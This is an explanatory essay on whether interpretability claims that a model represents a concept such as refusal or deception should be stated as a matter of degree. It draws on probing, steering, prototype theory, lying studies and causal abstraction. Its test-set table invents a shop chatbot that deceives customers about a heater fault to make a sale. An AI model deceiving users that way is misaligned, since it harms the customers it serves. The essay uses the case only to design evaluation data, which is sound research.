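# Should claims that an AI model represents a concept be stated as a matter of degree?

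## What it means to say that a model represents a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Many of its results are representation claims, which are statements that some part of a model's internal state stands for a named concept, such as a part of speech or deception. Researchers tend to state without qualification that a model represents a concept, but their tests usually show an internal state that tracks the concept imperfectly, though better than chance. This raises the question of whether representing a concept is a matter of degree, like the warmth of a room, or all-or-nothing.

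The claim "this model has a refusal direction" can be read in several ways. A chat model refuses when it declines a request, such as one for help with a crime. The claim goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found, for each of 13 open chat models, a single change to the internal state that made the model refuse even harmless requests. A reader could conclude that an engineer can tell from the direction whether a refusal is coming, that the model relies on the direction when it refuses, that no other part of the model does the same job, and that all of this will hold on untested prompts. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence, and researchers often don't make clear which one they mean. In a pilot study reported in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller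 and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the reported evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use only by convention. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and runs them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. These numbers are called activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, so researchers can treat activations geometrically. A direction is a line in that space, and moving along it changes the numbers in fixed proportions.

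Researchers expect concepts to show up as directions because of the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives, each concept has its own vector *c*, and the activation *h* is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts in play:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If a text is both French and angry, *h* contains the sum of a French vector and an anger vector, and a researcher can in principle recover either one by looking along its direction. But a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. Many researchers think that models represent more concepts than that by using directions that are almost perpendicular. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement, which is called superposition. A reading along one such direction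 also picks up a little of the others, so readings would be somewhat imprecise even if the hypothesis were exactly right.

A refusal direction is easy to compute. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ran a model on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at one fixed token position. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length one to get the direction *r*. The dot product x · r measures how far an activation *x* lies along *r*. The same method gives a direction for almost any two sets of prompts, including sets that differ only in topic, so the existence of a direction shows little until someone tests what it tracks.

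### What probes, steering and sparse autoencoders can show

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and returns a probability for each label, for instance 70% noun and 30% verb. Researchers train it on activations with known labels and score it on fresh examples. A high score suggests that the information can be extracted from the activations, but a probe for parts of speech can also score well by memorising that "table" is a noun. To detect such memorisation, researchers train a second probe on a control task in which every word has a random label. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) subtract the control score from the real one and use the difference, called selectivity, as their measure.

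Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information it decodes. Suppose a probe predicts refusals from the activations at some layer. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, in which case the layer under study may play no part in the outcome. They think the probe supports saying "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here".

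Steering tests for influence by changing the activations while the model runs. To push towards refusal, a researcher replaces *x* with x + αr, where α sets the strength. To remove the direction, which is called ablation, she replaces *x* with x − (x · r)r, which leaves nothing along *r*. If refusals rise or fall accordingly, she has a way of controlling refusal on the prompts she tried. This doesn't establish that *r* is the variable the model uses, because the vector may mix several concepts and other vectors may work just as well. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. Many of the directions differed substantially, yet steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmless and harmful prompts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) raises a similar worry about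 steering in general: "what exactly are we moving?"

With probes and steering, the researcher usually picks the concept first. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone, an approach that *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) classes as unsupervised feature learning. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. In the standard form, training minimises

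‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

where φ turns the activation *a* into dictionary entries, ψ turns the entries back into an activation, and λ sets the penalty for using too many of them. The entries are the features. Somebody, or another language model, then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a name, such as "apology". That name is a hypothesis. As Joshi and colleagues explain, quite different dictionaries can do about equally well on the training objective, and a name that predicts when a feature is active leaves open what the feature does inside the model. Such names can earn high scores even on random structure.

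Williams and colleagues note that researchers use the word "feature" both for a thing inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A representation claim pairs a vehicle with a content, and one can ask how well they match only after specifying both.

### Three conditions for representation

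Ordinary usage in machine learning does little to clarify what the stronger claim, that the model represents refusal, requires. Engineers apply "representation" to almost any internal encoding, while philosophers of mind usually ask for more, as Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and adapts them to language models. The internal state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the state to be wrong about the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

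A street map, an extended example in Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), meets all three. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, and a walker uses that information when she turns left where the map shows a left turn. If she only used the map to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry that information, but the information would play no part in what she did. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but no walker relies on that information, so on Yetman's account the map does not represent the ink. A map can also be wrong, for instance by showing a street that the city has since closed.

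Harding uses the example of BERT, an early language model, further trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher proposes that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be right, BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech across many sentences, later stages of the model must use that information to classify sentences, and the activation for this sentence must be the kind that normally occurs with a verb. Because the explanation describes an error, it makes sense only if an activation can be wrong about a word's part of speech.

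The condition about information already involves a quantity. Harding starts from mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The mutual information between an activation *h* and a property *Z* is the uncertainty about *Z* before anyone looks at *h*, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe gives a lower bound on it, because the probe's expected loss can never be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. If a property splits evenly between two values, H(Z) is one bit, so an expected loss of 0.4 bits means that *h* carries at least 0.6 bits of information about *Z*. Harding calls a probe successful when its average loss on fresh examples falls below "some threshold", but doesn't specify the threshold. Whether a probe counts as successful therefore depends on where the researcher chooses to divide a continuous scale.

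The condition about error is more contentious. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain why a system fails. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure on their own. For example, a map that gets only the highways right is as useful as a perfect map to a driver who stays on the highways.

It is also unclear what counts as an error. Landau and Keren retell a case from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a horse in poor light triggers the internal state that dogs usually trigger. We can call this a mistaken "dog", or we can say that the state stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there is no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, find the same choice in a network that nearly matches a simple description of its workings. If we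 keep the simple description, the network misrepresents the input on which it departs from that description, but if we adopt a more complicated description that includes the exception, the fit is perfect and there is no error. So to say that a model can be wrong about a concept, we seem to have to tolerate some imperfect fit between the model and that concept.

### Information, usability and use

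*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing senses of "representation" into three levels, which partly overlap with Harding's conditions. At the level of information, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. At the level of usability, the information must also bear on the system's goals or come in a format that later processing could exploit. The texture of the walls, for example, usually has no bearing on the goals of a rat looking for food in a maze. The format matters for the signal leaving the eye, which contains the identity of the objects in view but needs further processing by the brain before that identity is easy to read off. At the level of use, the state must actually affect what the system does.

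A linear probe tests whether information is usable, that is, whether a simple decoder could extract it. Steering and ablation are meant to test whether the model uses the information, but they are not sufficient by themselves. A researcher who has shown that a state has an effect must still show that it is the effect one would expect from that particular concept.

Considering goals also gives one answer to the puzzle about the horse. People often see faces in electrical sockets. If some brain area responded identically to faces and sockets, it would correctly represent "face or socket" at the level of information. But if the task is to find other people, the response to the socket is a mistake. Baker and colleagues concede that nothing at the level of usability determines which task should count.

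They do not rank the levels, which suit different purposes. An engineer who wants to build a new classifier on top of a model needs only information that the classifier can use, even if the model never uses it. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree over "this model has a refusal direction", because one means that the information is usable and the other means that the model uses it. These are different kinds of claim, so a direction that a probe can read but the model never uses is not a weaker case of a direction in use.

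### Membership, fit and confidence

Each level still allows for degrees, and people easily confuse three kinds. Degree of membership is how far a case falls under a concept, such as how far a given reply is a refusal at all. It would be the same if nobody looked inside the model. The replies that Joad and colleagues studied include requests for missing context and soft deflections, which plenty of speakers would hesitate to call refusals. Degree of fit is how closely the model's internal state follows refusal, or controls it, over many cases. Degree of confidence is how sure a researcher is entitled to be about the fit, given the tests she has run.

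Degree of membership, degree of fit and confidence can vary independently, as an invented example shows. A user asks a chat model for the right dose of a medicine. The model replies with some general advice and a question about the user's weight, but gives no dose. Raters place this reply halfway between a refusal and an answer, so its degree of membership is middling, and tests of how well a direction sorts other replies don't change that. A researcher tests a direction on 10,000 clear-cut replies, half of them refusals, and finds that it sorts 8,000 correctly. The fit is partial, 80% where guessing would give 50%, but she can be very confident of that figure for replies of this sort, because with so many cases the sampling error is under one percentage point. A colleague tests a different direction on 20 clear-cut replies, and it sorts all 20 correctly. His measured fit is perfect, but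 he should be much less confident in it, because a direction that is right only 90% of the time would pass the same test about once in eight attempts.

Three things are easy to confuse because each can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1: how far a concept applies to an input, how certain a probe's prediction is, and how confident the researcher is. When a probe returns 0.5 for a reply, the reply may be borderline, or the probe may be failing on a clear case. Harding's framework distinguishes these possibilities. It allows an input's true label to be spread over several values, and treats the certainty of the probe's prediction as a separate quantity, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. The researcher's confidence is different from both, and depends on such things as how many cases she has tried and whether they resemble the ones she cares about.

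The dispute over how to word representation claims is mainly about the fit between a model's internal state and a concept. The all-or-nothing view is that a model represents a concept if and only if its internal state meets a fixed standard, so a near miss does not count. Geiger and colleagues' strict definition of implementing a computation, which uses causal abstraction, has the same form. It requires the effects of interventions on a system to match exactly the effects of interventions on a simpler model of it. The graded view is that a model represents a concept to the extent that its internal state fits the concept, so a claim that doesn't state an amount is incomplete. Baker and colleagues similarly describe researchers measuring the extent to which a linear decoder can recover a property.

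## Defining the concept before testing for it

A researcher has to decide which cases fall under a concept before she can measure how closely an internal state fits it. For deception, she has to decide whether a white lie counts, and whether a true statement meant to mislead does. She can define the concept by necessary and sufficient conditions, which every case must meet and which together are enough for something to count. Or she can describe typical cases and judge others by how closely they resemble these. The choice affects how she should interpret a partial fit, because some of a probe's apparent errors may be on cases that the concept itself leaves unsettled.

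### Definitions and typical cases

In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) recalls serving on a London jury and hearing the judge define the crime of receiving stolen goods. The jurors had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that somebody had stolen it earlier, and that the accused knew this. All three conditions were required for a conviction, and together they were enough. People can easily be taught to label examples using a definition like this.

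Few everyday words have an exact definition. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, ask whether carpets are furniture. People buy them in furniture shops and install them along with the couches, but it feels slightly wrong either to call them furniture or to deny that they are. A definition can still be correct despite some vagueness, since it only has to be as sharp as the word it defines. A black cat is a cat that is black, even though some cats are somewhere between grey and black. But if a researcher defines deception in terms of intent, whatever is unclear about intent will also be unclear in the definition.

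In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch began to collect evidence that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. In a 1973 study that Laurence and Margolis summarise, people rated fruits from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Apples scored 1.3, strawberries 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. People also classify typical members faster and with fewer mistakes. For example, they confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is. These differences are hard to explain if being a fruit simply means meeting a list of conditions, because all fruits would meet them equally. Prototype theory explains them by supposing that people organise a concept around a central case, or a summary of typical features, and judge other things by their similarity to it.

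Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated why some members seem more typical than others. They took six categories, such as furniture and vehicles, and 20 members of each, running from obvious ones like "chair" to doubtful ones like "telephone". Each of 400 students received six of these words, one per category, and had a minute and a half per word to write down the thing's attributes. Rosch and Mervis then weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, and added up the weights:

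family resemblance of an item = sum, over its attributes, of the number of members that have the attribute

An item scores high on this measure if it shares most of its attributes with the other members of its category. Within each category, Rosch and Mervis ranked the items once by this score and once by typicality ratings from an earlier study. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

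No category had more than one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and for fruit it was "you eat it", which is true of much else. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why people feel certain that a category has a common core even when they can't name it. The word brings to mind the most typical members, which do resemble each other. Anyone who writes test prompts for deception off the top of her head can fall for the same illusion. Her first ideas will probably share features that plenty of deception lacks, such as a motive of personal gain, and a probe could learn those features instead of deception.

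Correlations between ratings and attributes can't show that shared attributes make an item typical, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings and controlled the overlap. Strings that overlapped more with their own category and less with the rival category were easier to learn and quicker to identify, and people rated them as more typical.

These studies provide less evidence about category membership than one might expect. Rosch and Mervis told people rating pictures that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one, which assumes that both are dogs. But the bottom of their scale covered both very poor examples and non-members, so a low score doesn't show which a rater meant. Rosch also later cautioned that her principles of categorisation were not a model of how adults mentally process categories.

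### What people count as a lie

In 1981 the linguists Coleman and Kay applied the same approach to the English verb "lie". They proposed that a prototypical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the addressee. On their view no single element is necessary, and a statement that lacks one can still be a lie to a lesser degree. They wrote a short story for each of the eight combinations of elements present or absent.

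After every story, readers chose between "a lie", "not a lie" and "I can't say". They also marked how sure they were that most other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for "I can't say". They recruited 71 native speakers of American English at a Californian university and kept the answers of 67. Adha's *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* (2023) reprints the stories and reports the mean scores.

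| Story | False? | Speaker believes it false? | Intent to deceive? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe ate the cake and denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.96 |
| Katerina says she is sick to avoid a test, and to her surprise she is | No | Yes | Yes | 5.16 |
| After a dismal evening, a guest praises the party but doesn't expect his hostess to believe it | Yes | Yes | No | 4.70 |
| Superfan, whose boss knows he has tickets for a game, calls in sick that day and turns out to have food poisoning | No | Yes | No | 4.61 |
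| Pigfat hides a trip to the pool hall by saying he will pass the candy store, which has moved without his knowledge | Yes | No | Yes | 3.66 |
| John asks Mary if she has seen her ex, and she says truthfully that he has been ill, hiding last night's date with him | No | No | Yes | 3.48 |
| A nurse confuses two charts and names the wrong operation | Yes | No | No | 2.97 |
| A golfer says truthfully that someone else stepped on the ball | No | No | No | 1.06 |

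The speaker's belief mattered most. All four stories in which the speaker believes the statement is false scored above the midpoint of 4, and the other four scored below it. Averaged over the other two elements, the speaker's belief that the statement is false adds about 2.6 points, intent to deceive about 1.5, and actual falsehood about 1.0. Coleman and Kay found the same order in their own comparisons. They also checked each of the 19 pairs in which one story has every element of the other and at least one more. *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on the Japanese blog hellog〜英語史ブログ, quotes their conclusion that in all 19 pairs most readers gave the higher score to the story with more elements, and that the result was statistically significant at the 1% level in 18.

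This is good evidence that English speakers weigh several things when they call something a lie, but weaker evidence that lying itself comes in degrees, because the score combines a verdict with a guess about what others think. A mean of 4.6 could come from readers who were all unsure, or from confident readers who disagreed with each other. Some labels are also open to question. Coleman and Kay classed Superfan's call as having no intent to deceive, presumably because his boss would see through it, but when Adha gave a version of the story to Hungarian speakers, one commented that the man's intention had led him to lie.

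Whether a lie must be false is still in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted. The dictionary definition requires a false statement, whereas the most widely accepted philosophical one requires only that the speaker not believe the statement and intend somebody else to believe it. Experiments have not settled the matter, partly because people's answers depend on the options they see. Adha describes a story by Turri and Turri (2015) in which Jacob tries to mislead federal agents about where his friend Mary is, but accidentally tells them the truth. Only about 10% of participants said he had lied when the alternative was that he tried to lie and "only thinks he lied". Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) objected to the wording and ran a larger study, in which 81% called it a lie,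 or 58% if the options drew attention to the statement being true.

Answers also vary between languages. Adha gave adapted versions of the eight stories to speakers of four languages and concluded that falsehood was the most important factor for the Indonesian and Mandarin speakers. The nurse's honest mistake averaged 2.97 among Coleman and Kay's Americans but 5.44 among 81 Mandarin speakers. Superfan's call averaged 4.61 among the Americans and 1.63 among 102 Indonesian speakers. The samples were uneven and the stories were not identical, so small differences mean little, but these are large. A researcher who translates an English test set for lying shouldn't assume that the original labels still apply.

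Mary's answer about her ex scores only 3.48 as a lie, but it is a clear example of deception, because she picks a true statement to leave John with a false belief. The guest who praises the party comes fairly close to lying but deceives nobody. A data set of true and false statements therefore doesn't properly test for either lying or deception, and it doesn't support a researcher's claim that a model "represents deception".

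### Typicality and membership

People give graded ratings even when membership in a category is all-or-nothing. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that people readily rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though a whole number is odd if and only if dividing it by two leaves a remainder. Graded ratings for "fruit" or "lie" therefore can't establish that membership in those categories is graded. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that people have two representations of a concept like "odd number", a core that works like a definition and governs the concept's logic, and a prototype made of typical features.

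Kamp and Partee (1995) and Osherson and Smith (1997) generalised the point by separating typicality from degree of membership. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains their case with birds. Robins and penguins are both indisputably birds, so each has a degree of membership of 1, but robins are more typical. Typicality can therefore vary while membership stays the same. Membership is still not always sharp. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, point out that it seems indeterminate whether carpets and clocks are furniture.

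Hampton accepts that the two measures differ but denies that they need different sources. In his threshold model, both depend on how similar a thing is to the prototype. Typicality keeps rising with similarity. Membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches some lower limit, climbs through a borderline region, and then stays at 1. If *S* is similarity, and *L* and *H* are the lower and upper limits of the borderline region, one version of the membership curve is:

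M = 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half of the region

M = 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² in the upper half

Suppose the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6 on some scale of similarity. A thing at 0.45 has a membership of 0.125, and one at 0.5 has a membership of 0.5. Things at 0.7 and 0.9 are both full members, although the second is more typical. Hampton compared ratings and yes-or-no judgements for 482 items in 17 categories, and a curve of this general shape, flat at the ends and steep in the middle, fitted the data well. So the case of the robin and the penguin shows that degrees of membership can't be taken directly from typicality ratings, but it doesn't refute prototype theory.

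The meaning of a membership of 0.6 is less obvious. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, everyone may be unsure, or 60% may firmly believe it and 40% firmly disagree. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked people the same questions again some weeks later. According to a summary quoted in the forum post *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people changed their answers on 22% of borderline items and under 3% of clear ones. Hampton adds that individuals were more consistent with themselves than with each other. A share of votes therefore seems to mix individual doubt with disagreement between people.

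Even when a concept has a sharp definition, people's judgements are affected by how typical an example is. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), Lupyan found that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, and that people often reject triangles whose sides all differ in length. They made these mistakes without time pressure, and even when they could state the rule correctly. Being odd is still not a matter of degree, but people who label data will sometimes get untypical cases wrong even with the definition in front of them, so a probe that disagrees with their labels on such cases could be right.

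Typicality can affect a probe's output too. A probe might give 0.98 for an elaborate fraud and 0.7 for a child's lie about a biscuit. Both are fully deception, and the lower score may only reflect how unusual the child's lie is among the training examples.

### Combining graded concepts

If membership does come in degrees, the degrees ought to combine sensibly when people combine concepts. Osherson and Smith argued in 1981 that the obvious method fails. Fuzzy logic, which replaces "true" and "false" with numbers from 0 to 1, uses these rules:

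not A = 1 − A

A and B = the lower of A and B

A or B = the higher of A and B

If a reply is deceptive to degree 0.5, it is also non-deceptive to degree 0.5. The rule for "and" takes the lower of the two numbers, so "this reply is both deceptive and not deceptive" is half true, though most people would call it simply false. The rule also fails for typicality. A perfectly red apple is a better example of a red apple than of an apple, but the rule can't score it higher as a red apple than as an apple.

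Kamp and Partee avoid the contradiction with supervaluation, which considers every reasonable boundary between tall and not tall. A man of 175 cm is tall on some boundaries and not tall on others, but he is never both on the same boundary, so "tall and not tall" is false on all of them. They define the degree to which a man is tall as the share of boundaries on which he is tall. If the boundaries are spread evenly between 170 and 180 cm, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2.

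This works because borderline cases can be ordered by height. Hampton objects that fruit has no comparable measure. People are readier to count tomatoes as fruit than olives, and the only plausible reason is that tomatoes are more similar to typical fruit, so the explanation again depends on similarity to a prototype. Deception is more like fruit than like height in this respect. Hampton also doubts that the contradiction rules out prototypes, since people may reject "A and not A" because of its form alone, without considering what A means.

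This difficulty matters in practice because many safety concepts are compounds. For example, a model gives a deceptive refusal when it says it can't do a task that it can do. This reply may be an untypical refusal, because it doesn't object to the task, but a clear example of a deceptive refusal. Taking the lower of its refusal and deception scores would understate how well it fits the compound concept. A researcher who wants to claim that a model represents a compound concept needs examples of the compound itself.

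### Building a test set

A researcher can test a model without first settling the dispute over prototypes. She can adopt a definition, collect typical cases of deception, marginal cases and cases that only look like deception, and record which elements of the definition each one lacks. Suppose she defines deception as communicating in order to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. Under this definition, a failed attempt still counts. The table applies the definition to invented cases in which a customer asks a shop's chatbot about faults in a heater. The heater has a faulty thermostat in every row except the third.

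| What happens | False? | Chatbot takes it to be false? | Aims to mislead? | Role in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has read a fault report and says "It has no known faults" to make the sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Typical deception |
| It has read the report and says "It passed inspection", which is true, to hide the fault | No | No | Yes | Marginal: misleading truth |
| It says "It has no known faults" to hide a reported fault, but the report was wrong | No | Yes | Yes | Marginal: accidental truth |
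| The customer knows about the fault and asks it to play a dishonest salesman, and it says "It has no known faults" | Yes | Yes | No | Look-alike: role-play |
| It has seen only an old product page and says "It has no known faults" | Yes | No | No | Look-alike: honest mistake |
| It has read the report and says "The thermostat can fail" | No | No | No | Clear non-case |

Many simple test sets would contain only the first and last rows. On those two, three different directions would score perfectly: one that tracked only whether the statement is false, one that tracked whether the chatbot takes it to be false, and one that tracked the aim to mislead. With all six rows in equal numbers, the first direction would be right on two rows, the second on four and the third on all six. Results for each row would also show where a direction fails, which a single accuracy figure would hide. The fourth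 row matters especially for chatbots, because users often ask them to write fiction or play a part.

All six rows concern the same product, so a direction can't succeed just by separating topics. Four of the rows also use the same reply, "It has no known faults", so a probe can't sort those four by their wording. It could still pick up other differences between the prompts, so each row needs many versions with different products and settings.

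Recording the elements separately also lets other researchers apply their own definitions without collecting new data. Someone who thinks deception requires the listener to end up with a false belief would reclassify the third row. Someone studying lying would exclude the misleading truth and might include the role-play. Coleman and Kay's approach suggests that researchers could also use the same labels to measure how much each element shifts a probe's output, and whether those weights resemble those of human readers.

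The labels for belief and aim are the hardest to justify, because people disagree about whether a chatbot has either. A researcher can record observable stand-ins instead. For belief, she can note whether the fault report was in the chatbot's input and whether the chatbot reports the fault correctly when it has no reason to hide it. For aim, she can vary whether the chatbot's instructions favour a sale. Even a reader who rejects talk of machine beliefs can check these stand-ins, but they are fallible, and later claims about deception probes depend on them.

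Several people should independently label each case that remains borderline under the definition, and some of them should label it again a few weeks later. The researcher can then keep the individual answers instead of a majority vote, and report a probe's results separately for clear and borderline cases. When labelers reverse their own answers on a case, a probe's disagreement with the label is weak evidence that the model fails to represent the concept.

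## Writing the claim as a causal model and testing it by intervention

A well-labelled test set settles which cases fall under a concept, but a representation claim is also about the inside of the model. A researcher can make that part testable by writing it as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. The researcher can then use these rules to predict what happens when someone changes a variable directly.

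The claim that a chat model has a refusal direction could be written as a simple causal model with four variables: whether a request is harmful, what it is about, whether to refuse, and the reply. Harmfulness sets the refusal variable, which together with the topic sets the reply. The researcher proposes that the refusal variable lies along a certain direction at a certain layer. To test this, she could run the chat model on a request for a bread recipe, but set the activations along that direction to the value they take on a request for help with a burglary. If she is right, the chat model should decline to give the recipe. If it starts discussing burglary, the direction also carries the topic. If it gives the recipe as usual, it doesn't use the direction in the way she claimed.

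Atticus Geiger and co-authors developed this kind of test in a series of papers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher might hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. To test this, she picks the activations where she thinks the network stores the first sum. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces those activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If she is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Unlike a probe's success, this would show that the network uses the sum it stores there.

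### A circuit for "same" and "different"

The definitions are easier to follow on a task small enough to check by hand. In the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test abstract reasoning, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of squares is like a pair of stars, and a square with a circle is like a star with a moon.

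In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues write the obvious solution as a circuit. The inputs A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1, meaning "alike", if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

In symbols, a causal model is a pair M = (V, F). V contains the variables and their possible values, and F contains one function per variable, which computes its value from the variables it depends on. With square brackets standing for 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, the circuit's functions are:

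B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], C = [B₁ = B₂]

Run(M) stands for all the values computed forward from the inputs. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0, which means the pairs are not alike.

An intervention changes one or more of these functions. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a function with a constant. If we fix B₂ at 1, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect the output, and for the input above C changes from 0 to 1. B₂ now indicates that 0 and 1 are the same, so the circuit gives a wrong answer. B₂ can therefore misrepresent its inputs, which is one of Harding's conditions for representation.

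### A small network that matches the circuit

A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. Geiger and colleagues build one with 13 variables: four inputs, two layers of four units, and one output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer and applies the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. With their weights, the first layer is:

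h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let p be h₁ + h₂, which is 0 if the first pair is the same and 1 if it is different. Let q be h₃ + h₄, which does the same for the second pair. The second layer and the output are then:

k₁ = ReLU(p − q), k₂ = ReLU(q − p), k₃ = p, k₄ = q

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "alike", and anything above 0 means "not alike".

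| First pair | Second pair | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | Sum before ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Same | Different | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Same | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Different | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike |

Copies of the paper may show the last two output weights as +0.99, but they should be negative. With plus signs, the network would output 1.98, meaning "not alike", whenever both pairs contained different values, and so would be wrong on 4 of its 16 inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger network of the same design, and its output formula subtracts these terms.

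Correct answers alone don't show that the network works like the circuit. To show that, we also need an alignment, which pairs parts of the network with variables of the circuit. Here each input xᵢ is paired with Aᵢ, the units h₁ and h₂ with B₁, h₃ and h₄ with B₂, and y with C. The second layer is unpaired because the circuit leaves out that detail. An alignment map then translates the values of the network's units into values of the circuit's variables. B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, B₂ is 1 if h₃ = h₄ and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if y is 0.

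The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate its activations into values for the circuit. In the other, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. In symbols:

τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(M with ω(i))

N is the network, *i* is an intervention on it, τ translates activations and ω translates interventions. The pair of translations is called an exact transformation if the equation holds for every intervention that ω can translate. The abstraction is constructive because each circuit variable has its own group of network variables, and the groups don't overlap.

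The map for B₁ should apply only to the values that h₁ and h₂ take on real inputs, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we set both units to 5 by hand, they are equal, so the map would translate them as "same". But if the second pair is also the same, the circuit outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, or "not alike", which is wrong. So the abstraction covers only states that the network can reach by processing inputs. Steering can push activations well outside that range, where a causal model that fits perfectly within it may predict nothing useful.

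### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using only values the network computed itself. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of its state on the base with the corresponding part from the source.

Let the base be 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0. The first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) on the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) on the source. In both cases y = 0.01, so the network's answer is "not alike". If we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base, the first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). Then p = 1 and q = 1, so the second layer is (0, 0, 1, 1), the sum is −1.98, and y = 0. The answer changes to "alike".

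The circuit predicts this because the base has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, while the source has B₁ = 0. Putting the source's B₁ into the base makes both variables 0, so C = 1. Neither input produces the answer "alike" by itself, so the swap can't have just carried over the source's answer. The 16 inputs form 256 ordered pairs of base and source. Either B₁ or B₂ can be swapped in each pair, and the circuit predicts the outcome of all 512 swaps.

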